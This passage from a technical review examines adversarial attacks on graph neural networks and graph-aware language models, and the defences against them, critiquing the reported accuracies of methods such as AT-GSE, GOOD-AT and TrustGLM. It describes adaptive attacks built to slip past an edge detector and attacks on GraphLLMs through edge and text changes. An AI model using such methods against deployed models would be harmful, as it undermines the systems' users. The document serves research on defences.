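The main published objection to the synthetic results, made by Jo, Hwang and colleagues (2025) in *On Measuring Unnoticeability of Graph Adversarial Attacks*, is that the analysis depends on a known optimal classifier and is difficult to extend to real graphs. Researchers often use a substitute test, accepting an attack as harmless to the labels if it preserves statistics such as the degree distribution, but the paper shows that such tests do not work well. Jo and colleagues ran PGD on Cora and then picked, from a larger pool of its proposed edges, those that disturbed a given statistic least. This cut the four measures they tested by 64% to 100% and weakened the attack by at most two percentage points. None of the measures reached statistical significance until the attacker had added more than 10% of the original number of edges.

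Gosch and colleagues had already given a reason to expect this. If an attacker takes a link within class A and a link within class B and swaps one endpoint of each, every node keeps its degree, but both links now connect different classes. Repeating the swap can replace same-class links with cross-class ones throughout the graph without changing the degree distribution. When Gosch and colleagues made Nettack preserve that distribution, over-robustness stayed almost the same.

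Jo and colleagues propose a learned score for how suspicious each edge looks, which spotted attack edges better than eleven alternatives in 23 of 28 tests. The score is useful for defence, but it does not measure whether an edge change alters the correct label, since a suspicious edge may leave the label unchanged and a plausible one may alter it. Theory has not yet provided a way to tell these cases apart either. *PAC-Bayesian Adversarially Robust Generalization for Message Passing Graph Neural Networks* (2026) derives tighter limits on the error of GNNs under attack, but it applies one worst-case bound to all edge changes, whatever their pattern.

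## Two later methods: spectral perturbation and out-of-distribution detection

If label-changing attacks are part of why adversarial training lowers clean accuracy, a defender could produce the training graphs differently or keep altered graphs away from the classifier. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks via Graph Subspace Energy Optimization*, shift the graph's whole pattern of connections instead of searching for individual harmful edges. They report higher clean accuracy than with ordinary training. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Neural Networks*, train a separate model to detect the attacker's edges and delete them before the GNN makes its predictions.

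### Graph subspace energy

The method of Liu and colleagues, AT-GSE, works on the singular values of the adjacency matrix A. A matrix stretches space by certain factors along certain perpendicular directions, and its singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σₙ are these factors. In a graph, the largest ones usually reflect broad patterns, such as big groups of connected nodes, and the smaller ones reflect finer detail. Graph subspace energy (GSE) is the sum over a chosen range:

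$$\mathrm{GSE}(A,\beta_1,\beta_2)=\sum_{i=k_1+1}^{k_2}\sigma_i(A),\qquad k_1=\lfloor\beta_1 n\rfloor,\quad k_2=\lfloor\beta_2 n\rfloor$$

The fractions β₁ and β₂ select which singular values are summed, and n is the number of nodes. When β₁ = 0 and β₂ = 1, the sum includes every singular value and is called the energy of the graph.

On Cora and Citeseer, GSE rises as LR-BCD or Metattack changes more edges. The same happens in the three-node graph from the first section. Its singular values add up to 2 before the attack (1, 1 and 0) and to 2.83 after the attacker links nodes 1 and 3 (1.41, 1.41 and 0). Liu and colleagues conclude that GSE indicates how robust a GNN is to edge changes.

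The added edges are a simpler explanation for the rise. The squares of the singular values add up to twice the number of edges, so an attack that mostly adds edges must raise that sum, whether or not the new edges do harm. An edge between two papers of the same class adds as much to the sum as an edge between classes. Liu and colleagues plot GSE only for attacks, not for harmless additions, so readers can't tell from the charts whether the rise reflects harm or only extra edges.

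### Training graphs with fractional and negative edges

AT-GSE adds the new quantity to the usual objective:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\tilde A\in\mathcal{B}(A)}\;\Big\{L(\theta,\tilde A)+\gamma\,\mathrm{GSE}(\tilde A,\beta_1,\beta_2)\Big\}$$

Liu and colleagues call the GSE term a regulariser, but it doesn't contain the model's parameters θ. It can only influence which altered graph the model trains on. After a warm-up on the original graph, each round works as follows:

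1. Take a gradient step on the adjacency matrix to raise the model's loss.
2. Compute the singular values. Keep the largest k₁ as they are, add a constant α to the next ones up to k₂, and discard the rest.
3. Rebuild the matrix from these values, and update the model's weights on it.

The published algorithm repeats the first two steps until it meets a stopping condition, so it may add α several times before passing the graph to the model.

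In the objective, ℬ(A) contains only graphs within a budget of Δ edge changes, but the algorithm never rounds its matrix to zeros and ones and never projects it onto the budget. A chain of four nodes shows what comes out. Its links are 1–2, 2–3 and 3–4, and its singular values are 1.62, 1.62, 0.62 and 0.62. Adding 0.5 to the two smaller values, and discarding nothing, gives this graph:

| Pair of nodes | Original link | After the shift |
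|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 1 | 1.22 |
| 2–3 | 1 | 0.86 |
| 3–4 | 1 | 1.22 |
| 1–4 | 0 | −0.36 |
| 1–3 and 2–4 | 0 | 0 |

Two links now have weights above 1, and the weight between nodes 1 and 4 is negative. An attacker who can only add and delete edges could not produce this graph. The 2019 method also trained on fractional edges, but it kept each change between 0 and 1 and the sum of the changes within the budget.

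AT-GSE uses the budget only as a guideline for choosing α. Liu and colleagues derive the rough rule α ≤ √(Δ/n) from a standard inequality, by which changing a few entries of a matrix can shift its singular values only slightly. But a slight shift in the singular values can change many entries. In the four-node chain, the rule allows α = 0.5 for a budget of one edge, and that shift altered four of the six node pairs.

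AT-GSE is therefore closer to adding structured noise to the whole graph than to training against a structural attack. This doesn't invalidate its robust accuracies, because the test attacks still change whole edges. The similarity to noise may explain any gain in clean accuracy, since noise on features and hidden layers also raised it.

### Results on Citeseer

The experiments are inductive and follow the 2023 design of Gosch and colleagues. The results below are for Citeseer without self-training.

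| Architecture and training | Clean accuracy | LR-BCD, 10% budget | LR-BCD, 25% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPNP, ordinary | 70.9% | 62.2% | 56.0% |
| APPNP, trained against LR-BCD | 72.0% | 63.0% | 57.8% |
| APPNP, AT-GSE | 74.0% | 68.5% | 65.2% |
| GPRGNN, ordinary | 59.6% | 54.1% | 45.1% |
| GPRGNN, trained against LR-BCD | 59.4% | 56.5% | 53.8% |
| GPRGNN, AT-GSE | 72.9% | 71.5% | 67.9% |

For APPNP, AT-GSE raises accuracy under the 25% attack by 9.2 points over ordinary training, while training against LR-BCD itself adds only 1.7. AT-GSE's clean accuracy is also 3.0 points higher.

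The gain in clean accuracy is less certain than the gain in robustness. Three points is about six of the roughly 211 test papers. Liu and colleagues also report separate runs for PR-BCD and PGD attacks, and clean accuracy varies between the sets of runs even though the clean graph is the same. Across the three sets, APPNP trained against LR-BCD has clean accuracies of 72.0%, 73.6% and 71.7%, while AT-GSE has 74.0%, 73.2% and 73.5%. AT-GSE's lead over LR-BCD training is therefore about as large as the variation between runs, and it trails in the second set. Ordinary APPNP stays between 69.7% and 70.9%, so the gain over ordinary training looks more reliable.

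Each figure is a mean over ten runs, but the runs probably didn't use ten different splits. Several clean accuracies have a standard deviation of exactly zero, which would be very unlikely if the test papers changed from run to run.

### Clean accuracy and a weak baseline

Liu and colleagues then compare clean accuracy on five graphs. Two are synthetic block-model graphs with two classes. In one, links mostly join nodes of the same class, and in the other they mostly join nodes of different classes.

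| Ordinary → AT-GSE | Cora | Cora-ML | Citeseer | Block model, same class | Block model, different class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 77.9% → 78.0% | 84.1% → 86.1% | 71.7% → 74.4% | 86.5% → 88.9% | 62.6% → 64.9% |
| APPNP | 79.1% → 82.6% | 85.5% → 87.8% | 71.0% → 73.1% | 78.2% → 80.5% | 57.9% → 60.6% |
| GPRGNN | 80.4% → 83.4% | 81.4% → 83.3% | 63.6% → 76.5% | 65.2% → 86.6% | 61.5% → 90.4% |

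Clean accuracy rises in all 15 cases. GCN and APPNP gain 2.2 points on average, while GPRGNN gains 13.0 on Citeseer and more than 20 on each synthetic graph. These last three gains depend on very weak baselines. Here is the ordinary accuracy on Citeseer in the 2023 study and in two places in the 2024 paper:

| Ordinary training on Citeseer | Gosch and colleagues, no self-training | Liu and colleagues, no self-training | Liu and colleagues, main comparison |
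|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 72.0% | – | 71.7% |
| APPNP | 72.2% | 70.9% | 71.0% |
| GPRGNN | 74.2% | 59.6% | 74.4% |

The two studies use the same numbers of labels and the same share of test papers, and their results for GCN and APPNP agree to within about a point. Only the GPRGNN results differ widely, and even those match in the main comparison. A harder dataset or a different learning setting would have lowered GCN and APPNP as well, so the most likely cause is poor training or tuning of GPRGNN in some of the runs.

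AT-GSE does not improve GPRGNN's clean accuracy on Citeseer when compared with the 2023 baseline. Without self-training, it reaches 72.9%, which is 1.3 points below that baseline (74.2%) but 13.3 points above the other (59.6%). The comparison of clean accuracies has a related flaw. It lists 76.5% for AT-GSE and 63.6% for the ordinary GPRGNN, a gain of 13.0 points. The main comparison also lists 76.5% for AT-GSE but 74.4% for what seems to be the same ordinary GPRGNN, which reduces the gain to 2.1 points. Liu and colleagues label only the smaller set of Citeseer results as free of self-training, so pseudo-labels may also have contributed to the 76.5%.

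The same happens on the block-model graph whose links mostly join different classes. GPRGNN reaches 61.5% accuracy with ordinary training, with a standard deviation of 8.6 points, and 86.3% when trained against PR-BCD. The architecture can evidently do much better than 61.5% on this graph, and Gosch and colleagues measured about 86% with ordinary training on a graph of this kind. AT-GSE's lead is 28.9 points over the ordinary model but only 4.1 points over PR-BCD training.

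The remaining gain, about two points for GCN and APPNP, doesn't depend on the GPRGNN baseline and is plausible, although the data have other oddities. Ordinary APPNP's accuracy on Cora-ML is 85.5% in one table and 82.3% in another. On the first block-model graph, its accuracy is 78.2% without an attack and 86.1% after one, so the two figures can hardly describe the same trained model.

### Robust accuracy beside the 2023 results

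Because baselines matter so much here, the table below compares AT-GSE with both the original 2023 figures and the rerun by Liu and colleagues. All results are for GPRGNN. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by accuracy under a 25% LR-BCD attack.

| Dataset | LR-BCD training, 2023 | LR-BCD training, rerun | AT-GSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 82.5%, 70.0% | 81.3%, 69.6% | 83.4%, 73.4% |
| Citeseer | 73.7%, 70.1% | 74.4%, 65.4% | 76.5%, 70.3% |
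| Cora-ML | 83.3%, 74.4% | 81.4%, 68.9% | 82.5%, 69.3% |
| Pubmed | 80.5%, 74.7% | 75.6%, 69.3% | 79.2%, 69.3% |
| WikiCS | 73.3%, 62.8% | 73.9%, 61.9% | 78.6%, 61.5% |

Compared with the rerun, AT-GSE has higher clean accuracy on every dataset and clearly higher robust accuracy on Cora and Citeseer. Compared with the 2023 figures, its robust accuracy is higher only on Cora, about equal on Citeseer, and 1.3 to 5.4 points lower on the other three datasets. The studies use different splits, so gaps of a point or two are weak evidence of a real difference. Even so, the results do not support the paper's conclusion that AT-GSE consistently beats earlier adversarial training. The evidence for its higher clean accuracy is stronger, and its lead there is largest on WikiCS.

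The Pubmed and WikiCS results come from a faster version, because computing every singular value of Pubmed's matrix needs more than 40 GB of memory. This version uses the Nyström method, which approximates the matrix from a random sample of its columns. On a graph of 1,000 nodes, it took 0.05 seconds per epoch, compared with 3.9 seconds for the full calculation.

The Nyström version multiplies the entire approximate matrix by α instead of shifting selected singular values. Most of that factor cancels when a GNN divides by the neighbour counts, so the model trains mainly on an approximate copy of the graph. Yet this version has the highest accuracy under PR-BCD on all three small citation networks, which casts some doubt on the idea that raising GSE is what makes models robust.

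Liu and colleagues argue that the Nyström version is especially robust to attacks without local limits. Their own LR-BCD results cast doubt on this, for the same reason as with GAT in the 2023 study. On Citeseer, the Nyström model's accuracy is 73.1% under a 25% PR-BCD attack but 68.6% under LR-BCD, even though PR-BCD has fewer restrictions. PR-BCD therefore did not find the worst case, which is at most 68.6%, and the model's apparent lead over the full AT-GSE shrinks from 5.0 points to 0.5. On Cora, the lead shrinks from 3.8 points to 0.7.

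An even simpler variant, RndGSE, uses no gradients. It alters the graph at random several times and trains on the version with the highest GSE. On Cora it reaches 73.3% under the 25% LR-BCD attack, close to the full method's 73.4%. On Citeseer it is 5.2 points worse than the full method under LR-BCD and 3.5 points better under PR-BCD. Liu and colleagues do not report results for random graphs chosen without regard to GSE, so the benefit may come largely from training on varied graphs rather than from high GSE.

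### The argument that adversarial training teaches wrong labels

Li and colleagues think that the trouble lies in training a classifier on altered graphs at all. Their argument begins with images. Apart from a constant, minimising the worst-case loss there is the same as minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_x\;\max_{x'\in\mathcal{B}(x)}\;\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y\mid x)\,\big\|\,p_\theta(y\mid x')\big)$$

The KL divergence measures how far the model's probabilities p_θ are from the true probabilities p, and it is zero only when they agree. Training therefore pushes the model to give the altered image x′ the label probabilities of the original x. The defender wants this as long as the alteration is too small to change what the image shows.

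On a graph, a node's label depends on its features x and its surroundings S, and the attack replaces S with Ŝ:

$$\max_{\tilde A\in\mathcal{B}(A)}\;\mathbb{E}\;\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y\mid x,S)\,\big\|\,p_\theta(y\mid x,\hat S)\big)$$

The target label still comes from the node's original neighborhood, even if the attack has made a different label more likely. Li and colleagues argue that this can happen without local limits because attacks tend to pick nodes with few links.

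In the synthetic graph example from the previous section, the node's probability of being in class A fell from 98% to 42% after three edge changes. A model that correctly gives 42% for the altered graph would incur a penalty of about 0.76, which it could avoid only by giving 98%.

Li and colleagues present this as a theoretical demonstration. It shows that adversarial training can teach wrong labels, but not how often that happens on a real graph or how much it lowers accuracy. They did not adversarially train a GNN to check whether it learned the wrong associations, and their evidence that labels change comes from the synthetic-graph study by Gosch, Sturm and colleagues. Their argument also applies mainly to training without local constraints. They accept that limits for each node or edge would be a feasible remedy, and describe their own method as a different approach from that of Gosch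 and colleagues.

The critique also applies to their own robust accuracies, because they count the original label as correct even when an attack has made another label more likely.

### A detector for the attacker's edges

Their method, GOOD-AT, treats the attacker's edges as out-of-distribution, meaning that they come from a different source than the genuine edges and look unlike them. On an image, adversarial noise blends into every pixel. On a graph, each added edge is a separate item, so a defender who recognises it can simply remove it. Training has four steps:

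1. Train an ordinary GCN on the original graph, and then leave its weights fixed.
2. Run PGD against it to produce an altered graph.
3. Train a small network, the detector, to tell the edges from the attack apart from the original edges.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 to get between 5 and 20 detectors. PGD draws its final edges at random, so each detector learns from a different attack.

The detector describes the edge between nodes u and v by joining four lists of numbers:

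$$e_{uv}=\big[\,f(\hat A,X)_u,\;f(\hat A,X)_v,\;x_u,\;x_v\,\big]$$

The first two are the GCN's outputs for the nodes on the altered graph, and the last two are the nodes' own features. Li and colleagues include the features because an attack can make the GCN's outputs unreliable.

At test time, GOOD-AT deletes every edge that at least one detector flags and runs the GCN on the remaining graph. It cannot restore genuine edges that the attacker deleted. This limitation is less serious because adding an edge to a node of the wrong class usually damages a GCN more than removing one of several good edges.

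Clean accuracy rose slightly as Li and colleagues added detectors, from 84.5% with five to 85.3% with 20 on Cora, and from 74.8% to 75.5% on Citeseer. This is surprising because GOOD-AT deletes an edge if even one detector flags it, and deleting genuine edges should lower clean accuracy. If each of 20 detectors independently flagged 1% of the genuine edges, GOOD-AT would delete 18% of them. Perhaps the genuine edges that the detectors flag are mostly links between classes, which a GCN doesn't need.

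### Attacks that try to avoid the detectors

Li and colleagues tested two adaptive attacks in which the attacker has full access to the detectors. The resampling attack runs PGD as usual, but when it draws the final edges it throws out any that a detector would flag and draws again until it has used up the budget. The other attack adds the detectors' average output to the attack loss, so that the search itself favours edges that look genuine. These are the accuracies on Cora:

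| Share of edges changed | 3% | 6% | 9% | 12% | 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GCN under PGD | 78.3% | 75.1% | 72.2% | 67.8% | 66.4% |
| GOOD-AT under PGD | 84.3% | 83.6% | 82.7% | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| GOOD-AT under resampling | 82.6% | 81.1% | 79.4% | 77.5% | 76.5% |
| GOOD-AT under detector loss | 82.9% | 81.7% | 80.5% | 79.4% | 78.6% |

Resampling does the most damage, but GOOD-AT still scores 10.1 points higher under it than an undefended GCN does under ordinary PGD with a 15% budget. All the edges in the resampling attack get past the detectors, so GOOD-AT has no more protection against it than an ordinary GCN. Li and colleagues infer that edges able to pass as genuine do little harm even without a defence. They conjecture that, in general, attackers must accept doing less damage to become harder to detect, but say they have not proved this.

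The attacks are a modest test of this attractive conjecture. Resampling first searches for the most harmful edges and then discards many of them, so it never searches for the most harmful set among the edges that the detectors would accept. The loss-based attack comes closer to doing so, but it considers only edges above a certain weight to save computation. An attack designed for this defence, like those Mujkanovic and colleagues built for seven earlier defences, might well be more effective than these two.

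GOOD-AT also did well on the altered graphs that Mujkanovic and colleagues had made to defeat other defences. Its average accuracy on Cora stayed close to that of a GCN on the clean graph. Those attacks were not designed to evade its detectors, though, so doing well against them is a minimum requirement. Under PR-BCD and a related greedy attack, accuracy with the detectors was at least 82% on Cora at a 15% budget, although the detectors were trained only on PGD attacks. All three attacks use similar gradients, however, and may well choose similar edges.

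### Detection beside ordinary adversarial training

Li and colleagues compare GOOD-AT with seven other defences but not with ordinary adversarial training, the method they criticise. The closest match to their setup is the 2019 experiment by Xu and colleagues, which was also transductive, used Cora and counted its budget as a share of all edges. The last column of the table below compares each defence with the undefended GCN in the same study.

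| Defence on Cora | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under a 15% attack | Gain over undefended GCN under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training at 15%, 2019 | 79.8% | 70.3% | 7.0 points |
| GOOD-AT, ordinary PGD | 85.3% | 81.6% | 15.2 points |
| GOOD-AT, resampling attack | 85.3% | 76.5% | 10.1 points |

GOOD-AT does better even under the adaptive attack, and its clean accuracy shows no sign of the 2.1-point loss that adversarial training caused at this budget. The clean accuracies are hard to compare directly, because Li and colleagues label 10% of the papers, about 250 instead of 140, and leave out papers unconnected to the main part of the network. The 81.6% is also uncertain, because the best result under a 15% PGD attack in the experiment on the number of detectors is 76.8%, and Li and colleagues don't explain the difference.

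In the transductive setting, the detectors also have an unfair advantage. Their examples of genuine edges include the real links of every test paper, so a detector could memorise those links and pick out the attacker's additions without learning anything general, much as if it had a saved copy of the graph.

Li and colleagues therefore also ran an inductive test, removing the test papers before training the GCN and the detectors. When PGD changed 10% of the edges, GOOD-AT had 76.0% accuracy on Cora, compared with 59.3% for a GCN and 70.3% for the best of three other defences. On Citeseer it had 69.2%, compared with 49.8% and 62.3%. Memorised links can't explain these leads, so the detectors must have learned something about attack edges in general.

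These inductive results include neither an adaptive attack nor clean accuracy, so they can't show how much accuracy the method loses on new nodes. They are also hard to compare with results for adversarial training. A tenth of the papers are test papers, so a budget of 2.5% of all edges allows about as many changes per test paper as a 25% budget in the 2023 study. An undefended GCN on Cora had 75.4% accuracy under the PGD attack at this budget, but 47.9% under LR-BCD in 2023, even though LR-BCD also limits the changes at each node. Evidently, either the PGD attack was much weaker or the extra labels helped a great deal, so GOOD-AT's 79.2% at this budget can't fairly be compared with the 70.0% of an adversarially trained GPRGNN.

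### A learned generator of edge changes

*AdvSynGNN* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) replaces the attack inside the training loop with a generator network. The generator gives each candidate pair of nodes a probability of having its link flipped, and a second network penalises graphs that look unrealistic. The classifier, a transformer with several other additions, trains on the resulting fractional edges.

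The full system has 75.5% clean accuracy on ogbn-arxiv, compared with 71.7% for a GCN. Removing the generator lowers its accuracy to 73.7% on ogbn-arxiv and from 81.2% to 78.3% on WikiCS. The generator thus seems to improve clean accuracy by two or three points, but the ogbn-arxiv result without it may be a copying error, because removing an unrelated component gives exactly the same mean and spread.

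Fu and colleagues report no accuracy under an adversarial attack. Their robustness test randomly deletes 5% of the edges of ogbn-proteins and adds the same number at random, which lowers AdvSynGNN's ROC-AUC by 2.1% of its original value and a GCN's by 8.0%. Random changes are a far milder test than changes chosen to do harm. AdvSynGNN is therefore another case in which training with perturbations raises clean accuracy, but there is no evidence yet on how it handles structural attacks.

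## Graph transformers and models that read text

AdvSynGNN's classifier is a graph transformer, a newer type of model. In *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers*, Foth, Gosch and colleagues (2024) designed the first adaptive attacks on these models and used one for adversarial training. This training improved robustness much more in a transformer than in a GCN, but the paper gives no figures for its effect on clean accuracy. Clean accuracies are available from experiments on language models that take graph data as input, although the adversarial training in those experiments perturbs embeddings rather than edges.

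### How a graph transformer uses edges

A GCN combines each node with its direct neighbours. A graph transformer uses attention, which lets every node draw on every other node, with weights computed by the model. Attention by itself does not use edges, so the architecture has to supply them separately. It can add a positional encoding, a list of numbers describing a node's place in the graph, to the node's features. It can also use an attention bias, which raises or lowers the weight between two nodes depending on how they are connected.

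Graphormer, one of the five transformers that Foth and colleagues attacked, uses both. Its positional encoding is a learned vector for each possible number of neighbours. Its attention bias depends on the distance d(i, j), the number of steps on the shortest path between two nodes:

$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp\big(w_{ij}+b_{d(i,j)}\big)}{\sum_k \exp\big(w_{ik}+b_{d(i,k)}\big)}$$

Here α is the weight that node i gives node j, w is a score computed from the features of the two nodes, and b is a number learned for each distance.

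In this example, Graphormer classifies node 1 of the three-node graph from the first section, without the positional encoding and with every w set to 0. The bias is 1 for distances of 0 and 1, and −2 for nodes with no path between them. Node 1 gives weights of 0.49 to itself, 0.49 to node 2 and 0.02 to node 3, for a score of 0.90. Once the attacker links nodes 1 and 3, all three weights are equal and the score is (1 + 1 − 3)/3 = −0.33, so node 1 is misclassified. Graphormer can learn to resist this attack by adjusting w, a term that a GCN lacks. If training lowers w between nodes 1 and 3 to −3, the score after the attack is 0.90 again.

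### Making the transformer differentiable

PGD-type attacks search over fractional edges, which Graphormer cannot process because it looks up its biases and encodings by whole numbers. It has no entry for a node with 3.2 neighbours or a path of 1.25 steps. Foth and colleagues therefore attack a relaxed copy of each model. The copy must give the same output as the original on any graph with whole edges, its output must change continuously as edge weights vary between 0 and 1, and it must not need much more computation to run.

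For Graphormer, the attack interpolates between the two nearest entries in the model's lookup tables for neighbour counts and distances. A node with 3.2 neighbours gets 80% of the vector for three and 20% of the vector for four. For distances, an edge of weight a has length 1/a, so an unlikely edge is long. Suppose two nodes are three steps apart and the attack tries a direct link between them. At a weight of 0.8, the link has length 1.25 and the bias is 0.75b₁ + 0.25b₂, where b₁ and b₂ are the biases for distances one and two. Below a weight of one third, the link is longer than the existing path, so the distance does not change. The distance bias then has no gradient with respect to the link's weight, and the attack has to rely on the neighbour counts.

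The other transformers need different treatment. GRIT describes nodes by the probabilities that a random walk leads from one to another, and these already work with fractional edges. SAN is harder. Its encodings come from the eigenvectors of the graph Laplacian, a matrix built from the edges and neighbour counts. The sign of an eigenvector is arbitrary, and when two eigenvalues are equal, so is the choice of eigenvectors, which makes the gradient unstable or undefined. Foth and colleagues approximate the effect of a small change δL in the Laplacian instead. For an eigenvalue λᵢ with eigenvector uᵢ, the approximation is

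$$\tilde\lambda_i\approx\lambda_i+u_i^{\top}(\delta L)\,u_i$$

with a similar formula for the eigenvectors. SAN also has separate attention for linked and unlinked pairs, so a fractional edge has to count partly in each. GPS combines Laplacian encodings with ordinary message passing between neighbours, and Polynormer uses no positional encodings but has local attention like GAT's. Both can reuse the methods developed for SAN, apart from a simple weighting of neighbours in GPS.

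### How fragile ordinary graph transformers are

With the relaxed copies, Foth and colleagues could run PR-BCD for 125 steps against each model. They tested the models on node classification and graph classification. The node task uses CLUSTER, a set of synthetic block-model graphs with six groups, in which one node per group has a label and the model has to classify the rest. The test graphs are new to the model, so the setting is inductive. The graph task uses the fake-news collections politifact and gossipcop, where each graph is a tree with a news article at the root and the users who retweeted it below. The attacker cannot change the existing tree but can add retweets by users from other trees.

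The table gives the lowest accuracy across the attack variants the paper compares. It leaves out GRIT's fake-news results because the paper appears to have swapped their two columns.

| Dataset and attack budget | Graphormer, clean → attacked | GRIT, clean → attacked | SAN, clean → attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLUSTER, 1% | 77.9% → 46.8% | 79.0% → 44.1% | 76.1% → 53.9% |
| CLUSTER, 1%, no changes at labelled nodes | 77.9% → 60.0% | 79.0% → 65.3% | 76.1% → 62.9% |
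| politifact, 10% | 92.0% → 66.5% | – | 86.0% → 77.0% |
| gossipcop, 10% | 98.0% → 38.0% | – | 98.0% → 87.5% |

On CLUSTER, a 1% budget allows about 20 edge changes, and most of them touch the six labelled nodes. Cutting off the only labelled node in a group can make the group impossible to identify, so part of the drop in accuracy is weak evidence about the model. Accuracy still falls by 13 to 18 points when the attacker cannot change the edges of those nodes.

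The fake-news task largely avoids the problem of label changes, because whether an article is fake doesn't depend on who retweets it. Graphormer's 38.0% on gossipcop is therefore a real failure, worse than random guessing between two classes. A GCN was considerably more robust there than some of the transformers. But on CLUSTER the transformers were more robust than the GNNs at small budgets, so neither kind of model is more robust in general.

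SAN's good results on gossipcop are somewhat suspect, because a random baseline lowered its accuracy to 87.5%, while the best gradient attack only lowered it to 89.5%. On Reddit Threads, a set of discussion graphs, edge changes computed against a GCN reduced SAN's performance more than the adaptive attack did. This may be because the approximated eigenvectors give poor gradients.

### Adversarial training of Graphormer

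Foth and colleagues adversarially trained only Graphormer, one of the least robust of the five, with a GCN for comparison. They used the fake-news data and the node injection attack. Their method adapts "free" adversarial training, which replays each batch of training graphs several times. In every replay, PR-BCD takes one step on each graph, and the method samples whole edges from the result. The model then updates its weights on these altered graphs, whereas the 2019 training loop did not train on whole edges.

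With a batch of 32 graphs, the method needs at least 64 times as many model evaluations as ordinary training, because the attack handles the graphs one at a time. It also has to recompute the positional encodings for every altered graph, whereas ordinary training computes them once in advance.

Foth and colleagues trained with a budget of 15% on politifact and with budgets of 5%, 10% and 15% on gossipcop, replaying each batch four to six times. They report that the GCN benefited little, while Graphormer became much more robust and beat the adversarially trained GCN by a large margin on both datasets. They plot these results without printing the accuracies, and do not discuss the change in clean accuracy.

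A small loss in clean accuracy would be hard to detect. The attack tests use the first 50 test graphs of each dataset, so each graph accounts for two percentage points of accuracy. At a clean accuracy of 92%, the standard error from the choice of graphs alone is nearly four points. Even a loss of about eight points, the average on CIFAR-10, would be a difference of only four graphs.

The gain in robustness fits the view of Gosch and colleagues that adversarial training helps most when a model can adjust the weight of neighbours. Foth and colleagues argue that attention provides this flexibility. This is plausible, but GAT also has attention, and adversarial training made it only about as robust as a GCN under LR-BCD. Graphormer also differs from a GCN in its encodings and depth, and no experiment separates the effects of these differences from that of attention. It might also have learned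 to rely more on the article at the root, which the attacker cannot change, and less on the retweets. That would be sensible for this task, but the gain would then be weak evidence of robustness on tasks in which the edges matter more.

There appear to be no adversarial training experiments on SAN, GRIT, GPS or Polynormer, so its effect on their clean accuracy is unknown. There is evidence that adversarial training benefits Graphormer, but no usable measurement of any loss in clean accuracy.

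### PGD training for language models with graph input

A GraphLLM is a large language model that receives a node's text along with information about the node's neighbourhood. In *TrustGLM*, Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2025) adversarially trained two GraphLLMs, LLaGA and GraphPrompter. LLaGA turns the neighbourhood into a sequence of embeddings, and a small network called a projector converts these into input for the language model. GraphPrompter encodes the neighbourhood with a GNN, then passes the result through a similar projector. The researchers trained only the projector in LLaGA, and the GNN and projector in GraphPrompter.

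Their description of the defence speaks of edge changes, but in the experiments the perturbations went into the embeddings that enter LLaGA's projector and into the input of GraphPrompter's GNN. The training is thus closer to FLAG than to the 2019 method. The test attacks do change edges. They are not adaptive, because Zhang and colleagues computed them against a separate GCN. PR-BCD appears in two versions, one that attacks each test node separately and one that makes a single set of changes for all of them. These are the results on Cora:

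| Attack | LLaGA, ordinary → PGD-trained | GraphPrompter, ordinary → PGD-trained |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 87.8% → 88.2% | 67.7% → 70.7% |
| Nettack, one node at a time | 50.0% → 36.5% | 60.5% → 66.1% |
| PR-BCD, one node at a time | 62.2% → 62.6% | 60.5% → 65.7% |
| PR-BCD, all nodes together | 74.9% → 73.4% | 64.9% → 68.3% |

PGD training raised clean accuracy for both models, but LLaGA's gain on Cora was tiny. It amounts to two papers if the test set has 542, as the percentages suggest. LLaGA's robustness did not improve, and its accuracy under Nettack fell by 13.5 points.

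GraphPrompter looks better, with gains of 3.3 to 5.5 points under attack, though much of this comes from a generally better model. Under the joint PR-BCD attack, it lost 2.8 points before the training and 2.4 after, so nearly all of the improvement there was already present without an attack. Under the other two attacks, the loss shrank by more than two points, which is some evidence of added robustness. GraphPrompter also started 20 points behind LLaGA, and a weak baseline is easier to improve, as AT-GSE's results for GPRGNN showed.

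Training on a single large gradient step gave similar results on Cora, with clean accuracies of 88.8% for LLaGA and 72.7% for GraphPrompter. However, Zhang and colleagues report that it caused significant declines in both models on a product network.

*Robust Graph Fine-Tuning with Adversarial Graph Prompting* (2026) adds adversarial training to parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which adapts a pre-trained graph model by training only a small number of parameters. The paper reports the best robustness on most of seven datasets, against changes to features, edges or both, and clean accuracy as good as or better than that of other fine-tuning methods. Like Tsipras and colleagues, it explains the clean accuracy partly by saying that the altered examples act as extra data when labels are few. That explanation does not cover cases where labels are plentiful.

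### Robustness to edges against robustness to text

Attackers can also rewrite the documents attached to the nodes. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graph-aware Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Olatunji, Boenisch and colleagues (2025) found that changing node features often harmed graph-aware LLMs more than changing edges did. Their defence, GALGUARD, uses a language model to correct the features and adapts existing GNN defences for the edges.

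The broadest comparison is *Robustness in Text-Attributed Graph Learning* (Lei, Yi and colleagues, October 2025), a benchmark of ordinary GNNs, GNNs with built-in defences and GraphLLMs on ten graphs of papers, web pages, social-media users and products. The GNNs received the text as embeddings from the language model RoBERTa, while the GraphLLMs were built on Mistral-7B. Two of the defended GNNs fall under "robust training", but they use random perturbations. None of the listed defences is min-max adversarial training, so the benchmark does not measure how much that would reduce clean accuracy.

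For test-time attacks, the setting was inductive, with 60% of the nodes for training. PGD, or a greedy relative of PR-BCD on larger graphs, changed 20% of the edges. Lei and colleagues computed these changes against a GCN and transferred them to the other models. In the text attack, the language model GPT-4o-mini rewrote the documents of 40% of the test nodes. The main results are average ranks across datasets, and they show a clear pattern:

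| Models | Edges changed at test time | Text changed at test time |
|---|---|---|
| GCN, LLaGA | Vulnerable | Fairly robust |
| GNNGuard (drops links between dissimilar nodes) | Robust | Vulnerable |
| SFT-neighbor (a language model fine-tuned on the text of a node and its neighbours), GraphGPT | Robust | Vulnerable |

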